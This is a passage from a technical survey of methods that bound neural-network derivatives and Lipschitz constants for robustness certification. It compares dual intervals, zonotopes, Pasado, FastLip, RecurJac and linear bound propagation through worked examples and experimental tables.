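| MNIST, fully connected | 9.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.0 × 10⁻³ | 6.7 × 10⁻⁵ |
| MNIST, medium convolutional | 7.8 × 10⁻³ | 1.8 × 10⁻² | 1.3 × 10⁻³ |
| MNIST, large convolutional | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 7.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.9 × 10⁻⁵ |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | 6.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| CIFAR-10, medium convolutional | 4.2 × 10⁻³ | 4.0 × 10⁻³ | 4.4 × 10⁻⁵ |
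| CIFAR-10, large convolutional | 4.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 4.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ |

The best result is a total width of 0.018, nearly 2% of the scale from 0 to 1, for contrast on the medium MNIST network. The pieces that pass need not be adjacent, so the longest unbroken range without a stationary point may be shorter than the total width in the table.

The test almost always failed for rotation on the large CIFAR-10 network, which had the smallest figure, an average of 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ radians over 100 images. The narrowest range was 0.000011 radians wide and was split into 25 pieces, each about 4.5 × 10⁻⁷ wide. The average therefore corresponds to a total of about five such pieces across all 100 images, so the test certified no pieces on at least 95 of them.

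Laurel and colleagues trained another seven fully connected networks on MNIST to study the effect of depth. These had three to nine layers, with 30 neurons in each hidden layer, and all reached at least 92% accuracy. The certified width fell as depth increased for all three perturbations. The six larger networks fit the same pattern, since the four-layer network has the largest certified widths on both image sets.

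The certified widths were also larger on MNIST than on CIFAR-10 for every architecture and perturbation. Laurel and colleagues attribute this to the smaller MNIST images, which have 784 inputs instead of 3,072. But the networks for the two datasets also have different weights and very different accuracies, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of image size.

A test can fail just because the derivative interval is too wide, so the decline with depth could come from looser intervals, from logits that actually change direction more often in deeper networks, or from both.

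## Why do intervals overestimate, and what does tracking correlations recover?

Part of the overestimate in the haze and contrast examples arose because interval arithmetic treats related quantities as independent. For example, if x lies in [0, 1], the difference rule gives x − x the range [−1, 1], although the answer is always 0. This is called the dependency problem, and in a network it affects derivatives as well as values.

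### A slope of 1 that intervals double at every layer

The function ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x, so its slope is 1 everywhere. A forward pass over [−1, 1] gives:

| Quantity | Values | Derivatives |
|---|---|---|
| x | [−1, 1] | [1, 1] |
| −x | [−1, 1] | [−1, −1] |
| ReLU(x) | [0, 1] | [0, 1] |
| ReLU(−x) | [0, 1] | [−1, 0] |
| ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) | [−1, 1] | [0, 2] |

The ends of [0, 2] correspond to both neurons being inactive and both being active, neither of which happens at any nonzero x.

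The output has the same value range as the input, so it can be the input to a second copy of the function. In that copy the two ReLUs have derivatives in [0, 2] and [−2, 0], and their difference lies in [0, 4]. After d copies the interval is [0, 2ᵈ], although the stack still computes x. Ten copies give a Lipschitz bound of 1,024, and thirty give more than a billion. Trained networks don't have this exact structure, but an overestimate in one layer can grow in the next in the same way. This fits the very large bounds that DeepJ returned for its deeper networks.

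### Why splitting at the kink fails

Splitting the input does not lower the bound of 2 here, although it usually tightens a bound. The obvious place to cut is 0. On the piece [0, 1], the input of ReLU(x) lies in [0, 1] and the input of ReLU(−x) lies in [−1, 0]. Both intervals contain 0, so DeepJ's branch rule evaluates both sides of each ReLU, and the derivative interval is still [0, 2]. The piece [−1, 0] gives the same result. Any other set of cuts also leaves 0 in at least one piece, so the largest bound is always 2.

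A less strict rule would solve this case by treating a neuron as active if its input interval is [0, u] and as inactive if it is [l, 0]. This works because on [0, 1], ReLU(x) equals x at every point, including 0, and ReLU(−x) equals 0. The analysis would then get a slope of exactly 1 on each half, for any number of copies.

Ignoring the other slopes at the boundary point is sound for a Lipschitz bound. If a is negative and b is positive, the output changes by at most |a| between a and 0 and by at most b between 0 and b, so the total change is at most |a| + b, the distance from a to b. The same argument works with several inputs, because the line between two points passes through the pieces one after another.

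The strict rule is needed for DeepJ's other task, ruling out stationary points. For example, |x| has a minimum at 0, but the less strict rule would give it a slope of −1 on [−1, 0] and 1 on [0, 1]. Neither slope is zero, so the test would miss the minimum.

The less strict rule also helps only if a cut falls exactly where a neuron switches. In a trained network, each neuron switches at its own parameter value, and evenly spaced cuts almost never fall on these values. Exact methods avoid the problem by working out which neurons can be active together.

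### Recording what two quantities share

Some of the lost information is easier to keep. Suppose two undecided ReLU neurons have derivatives s₁ and s₂, which vary independently in [0, 1]. The next layer computes their sum and their difference, and the output adds the two results. Its derivative is

(s₁ + s₂) + (s₁ − s₂) = 2s₁

which lies in [0, 2]. Interval arithmetic puts the sum in [0, 2] and the difference in [−1, 1], and so returns [−1, 3] for the output.

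A zonotope avoids this by writing each quantity as a centre plus multiples of shared noise terms:

c + g₁e₁ + g₂e₂ + …, with every eᵢ between −1 and 1

The range of such an expression is c plus or minus the sum of the absolute values |gᵢ|. (The noise terms eᵢ are ordinary numbers, unrelated to the ε of dual numbers.) In the example, s₁ is 0.5 + 0.5e₁ and s₂ is 0.5 + 0.5e₂. Then:

- Sum: 1 + 0.5e₁ + 0.5e₂
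- Difference: 0.5e₁ − 0.5e₂
- Output: 1 + e₁, which lies in [0, 2]

The e₂ terms cancel because both expressions refer to the same e₂. Zonotopes are exact through an affine layer because such expressions can be added and scaled without error.

Nonlinear operations lose information, and each one adds a new noise term to cover its error. The standard rule for a product keeps the constant and linear terms and covers the rest with one new noise term. If the factors have radii r and s, the new term has size rs.

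Zonotopes give the same bound as intervals, [0, 2], on the slope of ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), although the slopes of its two neurons add up to 1 everywhere except at the kink. The bound is loose because a zonotope analysis gives each undecided neuron its own noise term. Approximating each slope with a linear function of x does not help, because the slope jumps from 0 to 1 at the kink and any line needs an error term of at least 0.5 to cover both values there.

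### Forward mode on zonotopes

In October 2022 Laurel and colleagues published a construction that works with almost any method for bounding the variables of a program. It rewrites the program so that derivatives become ordinary variables. For y = softplus(x), the rewritten program has three assignments:

1. y = softplus(x)
2. d = sigmoid(x), the slope of softplus
3. y′ = d · x′

The analysis can then treat y′ like any other variable. If it runs on intervals, it reproduces DeepJ's dual intervals for smooth functions. If it runs on zonotopes, y, d and y′ share noise terms, so the analysis tracks how derivatives vary with values and with each other.

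The rewritten program also reuses results where it can. The exponential function is its own derivative, so the program copies the stored value. The derivative of the sigmoid is σ(1 − σ), which the program computes from the stored σ. Reuse doesn't change the result of an ordinary run, but on zonotopes it keeps the noise terms shared between the function's value and its derivative.

For smooth activations, Laurel and colleagues use a rule known as the Chebyshev construction. It encloses the curve between two parallel lines over the input interval [l, u]:

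1. Take the chord between the endpoints of the curve. Its slope is α = (f(u) − f(l))/(u − l).
2. Find the point t where the curve has the same slope, f′(t) = α. The gap between curve and chord is widest there.
3. Let δ be half of that gap, and place a line of slope α midway between the chord and the tangent at t.

The output is that line applied to the zonotope expression for x, plus δ times a new noise term. The rule requires the curve to bend in only one direction over [l, u], so it covers softplus, exp, log and 1/x. For other functions, such as the sigmoid, the analysis uses existing zonotope rules or falls back on intervals.

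The two-input softplus network from the earlier section shows the effect. Both inputs range over [0, 1], so they are 0.5 + 0.5e₁ and 0.5 + 0.5e₂. The input to h₁ is 0.707 + 0.354e₁ + 0.354e₂, which lies in [0, 1.414]. The chord has slope 0.664, and the widest gap is 0.055, at t = 0.680. The rule gives

h₁ = 1.135 + 0.235e₁ + 0.235e₂ + 0.027e₃

Carrying the derivatives through in the same way gives the following bounds for y₁:

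| Derivative of y₁ | Intervals | Zonotopes |
|---|---|---|
| with respect to x₁ | [0.415, 0.737] | [0.471, 0.682] |
| with respect to x₂ | [−0.085, 0.237] | [−0.029, 0.182] |

The row sum of magnitudes falls from 0.974 to 0.863. The true constant is 0.804, so the overestimate shrinks from 21% to 7%.

The remaining 7% comes from turning each entry into an interval before adding. If one pass tracks both derivatives, a and b, with the same noise terms, everything from h₂ cancels in a + b, which has a maximum of 0.804. The difference a − b never exceeds 0.670. Since the row sum |a| + |b| always equals either |a + b| or |a − b|, its bound is 0.804, which is exact. With m inputs there are 2ᵐ sign combinations, so checking all of them is practical only for a few inputs.

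Zonotopes are sometimes looser than intervals. The zonotope expression for h₁ has the range [0.638, 1.632], while interval arithmetic gives the exact range, [0.693, 1.632]. The zonotope's range is wider because the lower of the two parallel lines is below the curve at the left end. An analysis can avoid this loss by carrying both an interval and a zonotope for each quantity and using whichever range is narrower.

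### The haze experiments

Laurel and colleagues compared zonotopes with DeepJ's intervals on four fully connected MNIST networks, each with over 98% test accuracy. Three had 100 neurons in each hidden layer, and the largest had 4,106 neurons in total. The haze level ranged from 0 to each of the 17 maxima used in the DeepJ experiments. Each bound is an average over 1,000 correctly classified images.

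| Network | Largest gain over intervals | Zonotope time per image | Interval time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 layers | 6 times | 2.8 ms | 2.9 ms |
| 4 layers | 31 times | 4.1 ms | 3.2 ms |
| 5 layers | 216 times | 5.9 ms | 4.0 ms |
| 4,106 neurons | 11,850 times | 0.58 s | 0.12 s |

The gain grows steeply with depth, as expected if interval overestimates compound from layer to layer. It also depends on the haze range, peaking for maxima of around 0.03. For maxima below 0.001, the two bounds have similar magnitudes because narrow intervals add little overestimation. For the widest ranges, both methods overestimate heavily, so the ratio between the bounds falls again.

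These networks used softplus, not ReLU. The construction has no rule for branches or kinks, so the figures do not show how zonotopes would perform on DeepJ's own networks. The gain may well be smaller there, because a straight line can approximate the gradually changing slope of softplus, while the slope of an undecided ReLU neuron jumps and its zonotope expression contains little beyond a new noise term. Laurel and colleagues mention a 2021 method by Jordan and Dimakis that carries zonotopes through the backward pass, but only for first derivatives.

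The reported comparison did not use input splitting. On the largest network, the zonotope analysis took almost five times as long as the interval analysis, so the interval analysis could have been run on about five pieces of the haze range in the same time. Five pieces would probably not close a gap of four orders of magnitude, but a comparison at equal running time might give a different result on the smaller networks.

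The zonotope bound can be much tighter than the interval bound and still be too loose to be useful. On the largest network, the interval bound exceeded the zonotope bound by as much as 467 million. If the published ratios of the two bounds compare averages, and none is above 11,850, the zonotope bound was still at least 39,000 at the haze range where that difference occurred. With a gap of 10 between the top two logits, a bound that large would guarantee the prediction only up to a haze level of about 0.00013.

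### Bounding second derivatives

For second derivatives, the same construction gives each quantity x four variables: its value, its derivatives x′ and x* with respect to two chosen inputs, and the mixed second derivative x′*. An activation φ combines them as

φ″(x) · x′ · x* + φ′(x) · x′*

Choosing the same input twice gives an ordinary second derivative. Covering every pair of m inputs takes m(m + 1)/2 passes, which is 15 for five inputs and 307,720 for the pixels of an MNIST image.

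In the softplus network, the zonotope analysis puts the mixed second derivative of y₁ between about 0.08 and 0.26. The true range is 0.144 to 0.177. Since the computed range is entirely positive, raising x₂ always strengthens the effect of x₁ on y₁.

Second derivatives can also tighten a Lipschitz bound. For a single parameter such as haze, if the second derivative of a logit stays positive or stays negative over the whole range, the first derivative only rises or only falls, so the steepest slope is at one of the two ends. Two ordinary dual-number runs, one at each end, give that logit's local constant exactly. If the sign is uncertain, a limit on the size of the second derivative still bounds the slope. For example, if the slope at the centre of the range is 0.70, the second derivative never exceeds 1 in absolute value, and the range extends 0.05 to either side, the slope cannot exceed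 0.75.

Laurel and colleagues measured these bounds on a small softplus network trained to imitate a polynomial in five variables. They let each input vary by ±0.01 around a random point and repeated the test five times. Zonotopes gave bounds 4.2 to 4.8 times narrower than intervals did for first derivatives, and 3.9 to 7.0 times narrower for second derivatives. The second-derivative analysis took 0.23 seconds with zonotopes and 0.11 with intervals. The researchers did not use the second derivatives to bound a Lipschitz constant.

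### Pasado: one rule for a whole derivative expression

Differentiation adds many nonlinear operations to a program. One multiplication becomes two in the product rule, and one division leads to four nonlinear operations in the quotient rule. With zonotopes, each of these operations adds its own noise term. In 2023, Laurel and colleagues introduced Pasado, which encloses the whole expression for the chain, product or quotient rule in one step and adds only one noise term.

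The chain rule multiplies a slope f′(x) by an incoming derivative y. Pasado treats f′(x) · y as one function of two variables and proceeds as follows:

1. Evaluate the function on a grid of points within the ranges of x and y.
2. Fit a plane Ax + By + C to those values by linear regression.
3. Compute D, the largest distance between the function and the plane anywhere in the ranges.
4. Return Ax + By + C plus D times a new noise term, together with the exact lowest and highest values of the function.

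Sampling only helps choose a good plane. The guarantee comes from D, which has to cover every point, not just those on the grid. Finding the maximum of a function of several variables is hard in general, but here any point inside the ranges where the gradient is zero is a saddle, from which the function rises in some directions and falls in others. The maximum is therefore on the boundary. For the chain rule, Pasado checks the four corners and a few points on the edges, which it finds by solving equations in one variable. For the product rule, it checks 16 corners. The quotient rule also requires the roots of eight cubic equations.

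When x and y both lie in [−1, 1], the slope of the sigmoid, σ(x)(1 − σ(x)), multiplied by y has an exact range of ±0.25. Multiplying intervals one operation at a time gives ±0.534, the standard zonotope rules give ±0.303, and Pasado gives ±0.25.

Pasado's interval is the narrowest possible for each expression it covers, but the bound for a whole network may not be, because errors still build up from one expression to the next. The same distinction arises in a more general theory. In *Abstract Lipschitz Continuity*, Campion, Mastroeni and colleagues (2026) study programs for which small differences between properties of the inputs lead to proportionally small differences between properties of the outputs. They show that, under mild conditions, an analysis based on those properties can be free of imprecision. If the analysis uses other properties, its imprecision is at most proportional to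 the error in describing the input.

These guarantees concern the best analysis that a given kind of description allows, so they have little direct bearing on DeepJ or Pasado. The best interval for the slope of ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) is [1, 1], but DeepJ returns [0, 2] because it combines separate rules for each operation. Campion and colleagues note that their property can fail when one program's output becomes another's input, unless the two programs satisfy an extra condition.

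### How much Pasado gains

Laurel and colleagues repeated the haze experiment with newly trained MNIST networks and added three convolutional ones, the largest of which has more than 25,000 neurons. The table gives average running times in seconds.

| Network | Intervals | Zonotopes | Pasado |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 layers, fully connected | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.135 |
| Large, fully connected | 0.054 | 0.361 | 1.49 |
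| Small convolutional | 3.38 | 3.64 | 4.70 |
| Medium convolutional | 5.11 | 5.70 | 7.27 |
| Large convolutional | 115 | 212 | 191 |

On the five-layer network, Pasado's bounds were 4 to 100 times smaller than those from zonotopes for haze ranges wider than 0.01. They were up to 182 times smaller on the large fully connected network and up to 2,750 times smaller on the large convolutional one. Below a haze range of 0.001, the two methods gave almost the same bounds on the fully connected networks. Pasado takes much longer than the zonotope analysis on the small networks because of the regressions. On the largest network it is faster, because it has fewer noise terms to carry through the layers.

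Multiplying these gains by the 2022 ones would be misleading because the two papers used different trained networks and the largest gains may occur at different haze ranges. The bounds themselves also remain high. On the large convolutional network, Pasado lowered the zonotope bound by up to 199 billion. The zonotope bound was at most 2,750 times Pasado's, so Pasado's bound at that haze range was still at least 72 million.

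Pasado did produce a usable answer in a smaller problem, a climate model that computes the global temperature step by step. The question was whether a warmer start always leads to a warmer end, for starting temperatures from 275 to 400 kelvin and uncertain values of two physical parameters. After one step, the methods bounded the derivative of the new temperature with respect to the initial one as follows:

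- Intervals: [0.862, 0.978]
- Zonotopes: [0.868, 1.013]
- Pasado: [0.877, 0.976]

The differences are small at first but grow with each step. After 12 steps, only Pasado's interval was still entirely positive, which proves that raising the starting temperature raises the final temperature.

Intervals can become too wide to be useful when a program applies the same network many times. In one chemistry model, a neural network computes the rate of a reaction, and a numerical solver calls it repeatedly over 8 to 16 time steps. The intervals for the derivative were wider than 10²⁰ in 492 of 512 configurations. Zonotopes and Pasado both gave usable bounds, and Pasado's were on average 1.65 times narrower. In the configuration that Laurel and colleagues timed, Pasado took 47 seconds and zonotopes took 81.

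Pasado works in both forward and reverse mode, and its rules also fit other ways of tracking correlations, including linear bounds on each neuron. Unlike DeepJ's, its implementation assumes exact arithmetic, so rounding could in principle invalidate a bound. It also lacks DeepJ's ability to handle arbitrary branches, though it covers smooth functions such as tanh and the sigmoid.

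## How do bounds built from linear relaxations compare?

Dual intervals and zonotopes apply to general programs. A separate line of methods, begun in 2018, handles only neural networks and bounds the derivatives with respect to every pixel at once. These methods express each quantity as a linear function of others and replace it with an interval only at the end.

### Linear bounds on neuron values

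A linear relaxation encloses a nonlinear function between two linear ones. If the input z of a ReLU neuron lies in [l, u] and that interval contains zero in its interior, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, use the bounds

u/(u − l) · z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u/(u − l) · (z − l)

For z in [−1, 1], the two lines are z/2 and (z + 1)/2. Substituting such bounds layer by layer gives a lower and an upper bound on each neuron's input, both linear in the pixels. The method inserts the range of each pixel only after terms have cancelled in these linear functions.

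The earlier network had two active neurons, h₁ = ReLU(x + 2) and h₂ = ReLU(2 − x), and the output ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 3). Interval arithmetic could not determine whether the output neuron was active. If h₁ and h₂ are written as linear functions of x, the output neuron's input is (x + 2) + (2 − x) − 3 = 1, so the neuron is always active and its slope is known.

### FastLip: sorting the neurons

FastLip, the method of Weng and colleagues, uses these bounds to sort neurons into always active (slope 1), always inactive (slope 0) and undecided. In a network with one hidden layer, each derivative is a sum over hidden neurons of output weight times slope times input weight. Suppose four neurons have weight products of 3, 2, −4 and 5. If the first is active, the next two are undecided and the last is inactive, the derivative lies in

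3 + [0, 2] + [−4, 0] = [−1, 5]

For deeper networks, FastLip repeats this step with the intervals from the previous layer in place of the weights. It therefore bounds derivatives with ordinary interval arithmetic, and its advantage over a dual-interval pass comes from tighter bounds on neuron values. Like an interval pass, FastLip can run forward or backward through the network.

Averaged over 100 MNIST images, FastLip certified that every pixel could change by up to 0.027 without altering the prediction of a two-layer network with 20 neurons per layer. The smallest change that does alter the prediction was 0.078, or 2.9 times as large. With a third layer, the figures were 0.014 and 0.068, and the ratio rose to 4.8. On a two-layer network with 1,024 neurons per layer, FastLip took about 0.2 seconds per image to certify a change of 0.025, nearly ten times the change certified by multiplying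 layer norms.

Fast-Lin, a companion method, produces a certificate without a Lipschitz constant by applying the linear bounds directly to the class scores. It certified 0.031 on that larger network, more than FastLip did. For disturbances measured in the ℓ1 norm, however, FastLip certified more, 5.10 compared with 3.88 for Fast-Lin.

### RecurJac: using known signs

*RecurJac* (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2018) improved on the part of FastLip that bounds derivatives. It works backwards from the outputs. At each layer it already has an interval for J, the derivative of an output with respect to a neuron's value. It must multiply J by the neuron's slope and by the weight w connecting that neuron to the layer below, then sum over neurons.

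If the interval for J lies entirely on one side of zero, the sign of Jw is known, and this determines which end of the slope range gives the largest product. RecurJac fixes the slope at that end, so the neuron acts as a constant multiplier and the weights on either side of it combine into a single matrix. This leaves the same problem for a network with one layer fewer, which RecurJac solves recursively. If the sign of J is unknown, RecurJac uses the interval for J instead.

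The example above shows the difference even if the last neuron stays undecided, with a slope s in [0, 1]. The derivatives of the output with respect to h₁ and h₂ both equal s, but an ordinary backward interval pass lets them vary independently and returns [−1, 1]. Since s is never negative, RecurJac first adds the weights of the two paths, 1 and −1, and then multiplies the sum by s, which gives the exact derivative, 0.

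RecurJac applies the same idea to the ℓ∞ norm. If an entry's sign is known, its absolute value is either the entry or its negative, so the absolute values of all such entries in a row sum to a single linear expression. Bounding that expression as a whole avoids adding up worst cases that cannot occur together. The method also works with tanh, the sigmoid and other activations whose slope is nonnegative and bounded.

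On a ten-layer fully connected CIFAR-10 network with about 7,800 hidden neurons, RecurJac took 10.5 seconds per bound on one CPU core, compared with 2.4 seconds for the non-recursive baseline. Across the test networks, its bounds were up to two orders of magnitude smaller than FastLip's.

Zhang and colleagues also ran the recursion forward, from inputs to outputs. This usually gave slightly tighter bounds than running it backward, but two versions took one hour and five hours on the CIFAR-10 network. The faster one took about 340 times as long as the backward run, which is close to the network's ratio of inputs to outputs (3,072 to 10).

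The certification uses the fact that a smaller ball has a smaller constant. Let L(t) be the constant for the ball of radius t around an image s. At distance t from s, the output changes by at most L(t) per unit of distance, so the total change out to radius R is at most the integral of L(t) from 0 to R, which is never more than R times L(R). Using 30 steps for the integral, RecurJac certified an average pixel change of 0.086 on a four-layer MNIST network trained to resist attacks, while FastLip certified 0.053.

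### Linear bounds on the derivatives

RecurJac still loses information whenever the sign of J is unknown. *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2022) replaces the interval in this case with a linear relaxation.

Let J lie in [L, U], with L negative and U positive, and let s be the slope of an undecided ReLU neuron. For any given J, the product sJ lies somewhere between 0 and J:

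min(J, 0) ≤ sJ ≤ max(J, 0)

The upper limit is ReLU(J) and the lower one is −ReLU(−J). Each has a kink at zero, so neither is linear in J. The upper limit bends upwards and therefore stays below the straight line joining its endpoints, (L, 0) and (U, U). The lower limit bends downwards and stays above the line joining (L, L) and (U, 0). This gives

L(U − J)/(U − L) ≤ sJ ≤ U(J − L)/(U − L)

For J in [−1, 1], the lower and upper bounds are (J − 1)/2 and (J + 1)/2. Shi and colleagues prove that any other valid line is looser at every J strictly between L and U.

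RecurJac's interval for the same product is L ≤ sJ ≤ U, which amounts to two horizontal lines. They contain no J, so any relation between this derivative and others disappears. A small network shows how much this can matter. Let x lie in [−1, 1], and let

h₁ = ReLU(x + 0.5), h₂ = ReLU(x − 0.5)

y = ReLU(h₁ − h₂ − 0.5) + ReLU(h₂ − h₁ + 0.5)

The output equals |x| for x between −0.5 and 0.5 and stays at 0.5 outside that range, so the true Lipschitz constant is 1. All four neurons switch within the region, so they are undecided. The first two neurons have slopes t₁ and t₂, and the later two have slopes s₁ and s₂. The derivatives of y with respect to h₁ and h₂ are J₁ = s₁ − s₂ and J₂ = s₂ − s₁, each in [−1, 1]. The derivative with respect to x is t₁J₁ + t₂J₂.

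- With intervals, each term lies in [−1, 1] and the sum in [−2, 2]. RecurJac gives this result because neither sign is known, and so does a forward pass over dual intervals.
- With linear bounds, the sum is at most (J₁ + 1)/2 + (J₂ + 1)/2 = 1 + (J₁ + J₂)/2. Since J₂ = −J₁, this equals 1. The lower bound is −1 in the same way, so the Lipschitz bound is 1, which is exact.

To automate this, Shi and colleagues write the backward computation of the Clarke Jacobian as a graph of operations attached to the original network. Existing software that propagates linear bounds through networks, including convolutional layers on a GPU, can then process both parts. The last operation is the ℓ∞ norm, which requires a relaxation of the absolute value. If an entry J of the Jacobian lies in [−1, 3], its absolute value is at most 1.5 + 0.5J, while RecurJac's bound is the constant 3. The calculation starts from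 the norm and substitutes linear bounds until only the last weight matrix, a constant, remains.

RecurJac is a special case of this scheme. When the sign of J is known, both methods use the same sloped lines, such as 0 ≤ sJ ≤ J for positive J. When the sign is unknown, RecurJac uses horizontal lines. If this scheme uses them too, the two methods return identical bounds on the Jacobian, given the same bounds on the slopes. RecurJac generally uses the interval even for an active neuron, where sJ equals J and needs no relaxation.

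The linear method tracks how derivatives depend on later slopes, but it lets each undecided slope vary freely. Its bound for ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) is therefore 2, the same as with intervals. No relaxation can fix this by itself, because the slope would reach 2 if both neurons could be active together.

### Branching on undecided neurons

When time allows, Shi and colleagues tighten the result with branch and bound, a search that divides the problem into cases:

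1. Take the case with the highest current bound. At the start there is only one, the whole problem.
2. Choose an undecided neuron in it and create two new cases, one with the neuron inactive and one with it active.
3. Bound both cases, and repeat until time runs out or no undecided neurons remain.

The result is the highest bound among the remaining cases. It is sound no matter when the search stops, because the cases together cover every possibility. To choose a neuron, the program estimates how much of the gap between the two relaxation lines would close, and weights that estimate by the neuron's effect on the final bound.

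The search does not always reach the exact constant. On a four-layer test network, it finished in 16 seconds, well within its one-minute limit, with a bound of 12.36 when the true constant was 12.32. This is probably because fixing one neuron as active or inactive does not update the intervals of the others, so the search can include combinations of neuron states that no input produces. If so, for ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) it would keep the case in which both neurons are active, and the bound would stay at 2, although the true constant is 1.

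### Bounds and times on test networks

Shi and colleagues compared the methods on small networks trained on synthetic data, with 16 inputs and ten classes. The table shows how the bounds depend on the radius of the ℓ∞ ball for a three-layer network with 64 neurons per hidden layer. The true constants come from the exact solver of Jordan and Dimakis, run with a time limit of 1,000 seconds per problem.

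| Radius | True constant | RecurJac | Linear bounds | Linear bounds with branching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 15.49 | 15.49 | 15.49 | 15.49 |
| 0.05 | 15.71 | 16.17 | 16.00 | 15.82 |
| 0.1 | not found in time | 20.25 | 17.45 | 16.30 |
| 0.2 | not found in time | 65.28 | 40.34 | 32.70 |

RecurJac took 17 to 19 seconds, and the linear method took 4 to 6 seconds. Branching raised the total to between 5 and 60 seconds. At radius 0.05, the exact solver took 404 seconds.

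All the methods agree in a small region because few neurons are undecided there. At radius 0.2, RecurJac and the unbranched linear method give looser bounds than the product of the layer norms, which is 33.02 and holds for every input. A user can also compute that product and keep the smaller bound.

The gap between the methods grows with depth. On an eight-layer network with 32 neurons per layer, RecurJac gave a bound of 195, while the linear method gave 36 without branching and 30 with it. But on a two-layer network, the linear method without branching gave 16.00, slightly looser than RecurJac's 15.45. The optimality theorem does not rule this out, because it compares relaxations of one neuron with given input bounds, and the two implementations may have used different bounds on the neuron values.

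The next table gives averages over 100 test images. The times are for the linear method without branching, on one GPU. TinyImageNet contains 64 × 64 colour photographs in 200 classes.

| Network | Product of layer norms | RecurJac | Linear bounds | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 3 layers, fully connected | 3,257 | 1,091 | 688 | 5 |
| MNIST, 4 layers, convolutional | 80,240 | 12,515 | 5,473 | 8 |
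| CIFAR-10, 4 layers, convolutional | 1.7 million | 79,275 | 18,638 | 11 |
| CIFAR-10, 6 layers, convolutional | 365 million | 12.5 million | 1.05 million | 30 |
| TinyImageNet, 4 layers, convolutional | 1.5 million | 24,032 | 4,557 | 95 |
| TinyImageNet, 6 layers, convolutional | 87 million | 714,189 | 25,096 | 137 |

RecurJac's own software could not handle the CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet networks, so Shi and colleagues implemented its relaxation in their framework. The largest network, the six-layer one for CIFAR-10, has about 94,000 neurons, judging from its layer sizes. Branching for a minute lowered the bound from 688 to 397 on the small MNIST network, but it lowered the bound only from 5,473 to 5,459 on the convolutional MNIST network.

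If the top two logits differ by 10, a bound of 397 would guarantee that the prediction stays the same for changes of up to 0.013 per pixel, or about three grey levels if pixels run from 0 to 1. A bound of 1.05 million would guarantee this only for changes of up to about a thousandth of a grey level. These figures assume that the analysed region includes changes of that size, but the paper gives no radius for the image tests. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that networks with tens of convolutional layers remain difficult, and that the bounds may be much looser for norms other than ℓ∞.

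### Comparison with forward dual intervals

None of the papers that introduced DeepJ, Pasado, RecurJac and the linear method tests dual intervals and linear relaxations on the same problem. Shi and colleagues mention DeepJ only to note that it addresses perturbations described by a single number, while they consider high-dimensional ones. Their closest comparison is with LipBaB, a 2021 method that combines interval bounds with branching. On the small MNIST network, LipBaB reached a bound of 948 after about a minute, while the linear method reached 688 in five seconds without branching. This suggests that intervals lose considerable precision, but LipBaB is a different algorithm from DeepJ.

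The linear method clearly takes less computation to bound the constant over all pixels. DeepJ needed about 0.15 seconds per image for one haze parameter on its largest CIFAR-10 network, which has 62,000 neurons. At that rate, the 3,072 passes needed to cover all pixels would take nearly eight minutes. The linear method took 30 seconds on a network 50% larger, though it ran on a GPU and DeepJ ran on a 14-core CPU.

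DeepJ needs only one pass when there is one parameter. The linear method would save much less computation in this case, because it must still bound the derivatives at every intermediate layer before it can relax them. The extra computation might be worthwhile if it lowered the bound by several orders of magnitude, as zonotopes did on deep softplus networks. Haze would be a fair test because both methods can handle it.

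Shi and colleagues ran one experiment with a single varying input. They trained a four-layer network to predict whether a person has a high income, then checked whether its output always rises as one feature goes from its lowest to its highest value. The linear method proved this for age in 40% of 100 test cases, and RecurJac in 32%. For weekly working hours, the figures were 98% and 95%. One could attempt the same proof with a forward pass over dual intervals, splitting the input if necessary, but none of these papers includes that test.

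DeepJ covers a wider range of functions than the relaxations described here, which handle affine layers and activations. Zhang and colleagues also show how to rewrite max pooling as extra ReLU layers. The division in a contrast adjustment and the sines in a rotation would each need one relaxation for the function and another for its derivative. DeepJ needs only one short rule per operation, so it is easier to implement and check.

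### Grafting linear functions into a network

These methods all analyse a finished network. *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* instead changes the network so that it has fewer undecided neurons. It replaces selected ReLUs with linear functions γz + ω, whose slope γ and offset ω are learned during further training. A linear function needs no relaxation, so it adds no error to the bound. Undecided neurons with wide output intervals and large weights to the next layer get priority for replacement.

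The experiments used a small convolutional CIFAR-10 network. Verified accuracy is the share of images for which a separate verifier proved that the prediction stays correct when each pixel changes by up to 2/255.

| Training | Local Lipschitz constant | Accuracy | Verified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| On attacked images | 65.95 | 80.1% | 36.7% |
| To minimise proven error bounds | 20.82 | 61.5% | 49.5% |
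| On attacked images, with grafting | 16.63 | 71.1% | 52.0% |

The fall from 65.95 to 16.63 is due to more than grafting, because the grafted network also had 30% of its weights removed and was trained with a penalty on large weights and an extra term that discourages undecided neurons. Choosing the neurons with the lowest scores instead of the highest gave 17.49, so the choice of neurons accounts for little of the improvement.

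The paper does not identify the method used to compute its reported constants. It claims that replacing undecided ReLUs with lines of slope at most 1 never raises the local Lipschitz constant, but its proof uses a different quantity, the width of the output's range divided by the width of the input's. For |x| on [−1, 1], this ratio is 0.5, while the Lipschitz constant is 1. The claim can also fail for the Lipschitz constant itself. The difference of two identical neurons, ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), is always 0, but replacing the second with 0.4x gives a slope of 0.6 for positive x. The drop in the measured constants is therefore an experimental result that the theorem does not establish.

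### Transformers

The published experiments with FastLip, RecurJac and the linear method include no transformers, so they don't show how tight such bounds would be for these networks. Dot-product attention has no global Lipschitz constant, but it has a finite local one on any bounded region.

A 2019 method by Shi and others already uses linear relaxations to bound a transformer's outputs, including a relaxation for the product of two varying quantities. Bounding the derivatives is harder. Attention computes a weighted average Σpᵢvᵢ in which both the weights pᵢ and the vectors vᵢ depend on the input. Its derivative contains the terms pᵢ′vᵢ and pᵢvᵢ′. The weights come from a softmax, which exponentiates scores zᵢ and divides by their sum, so

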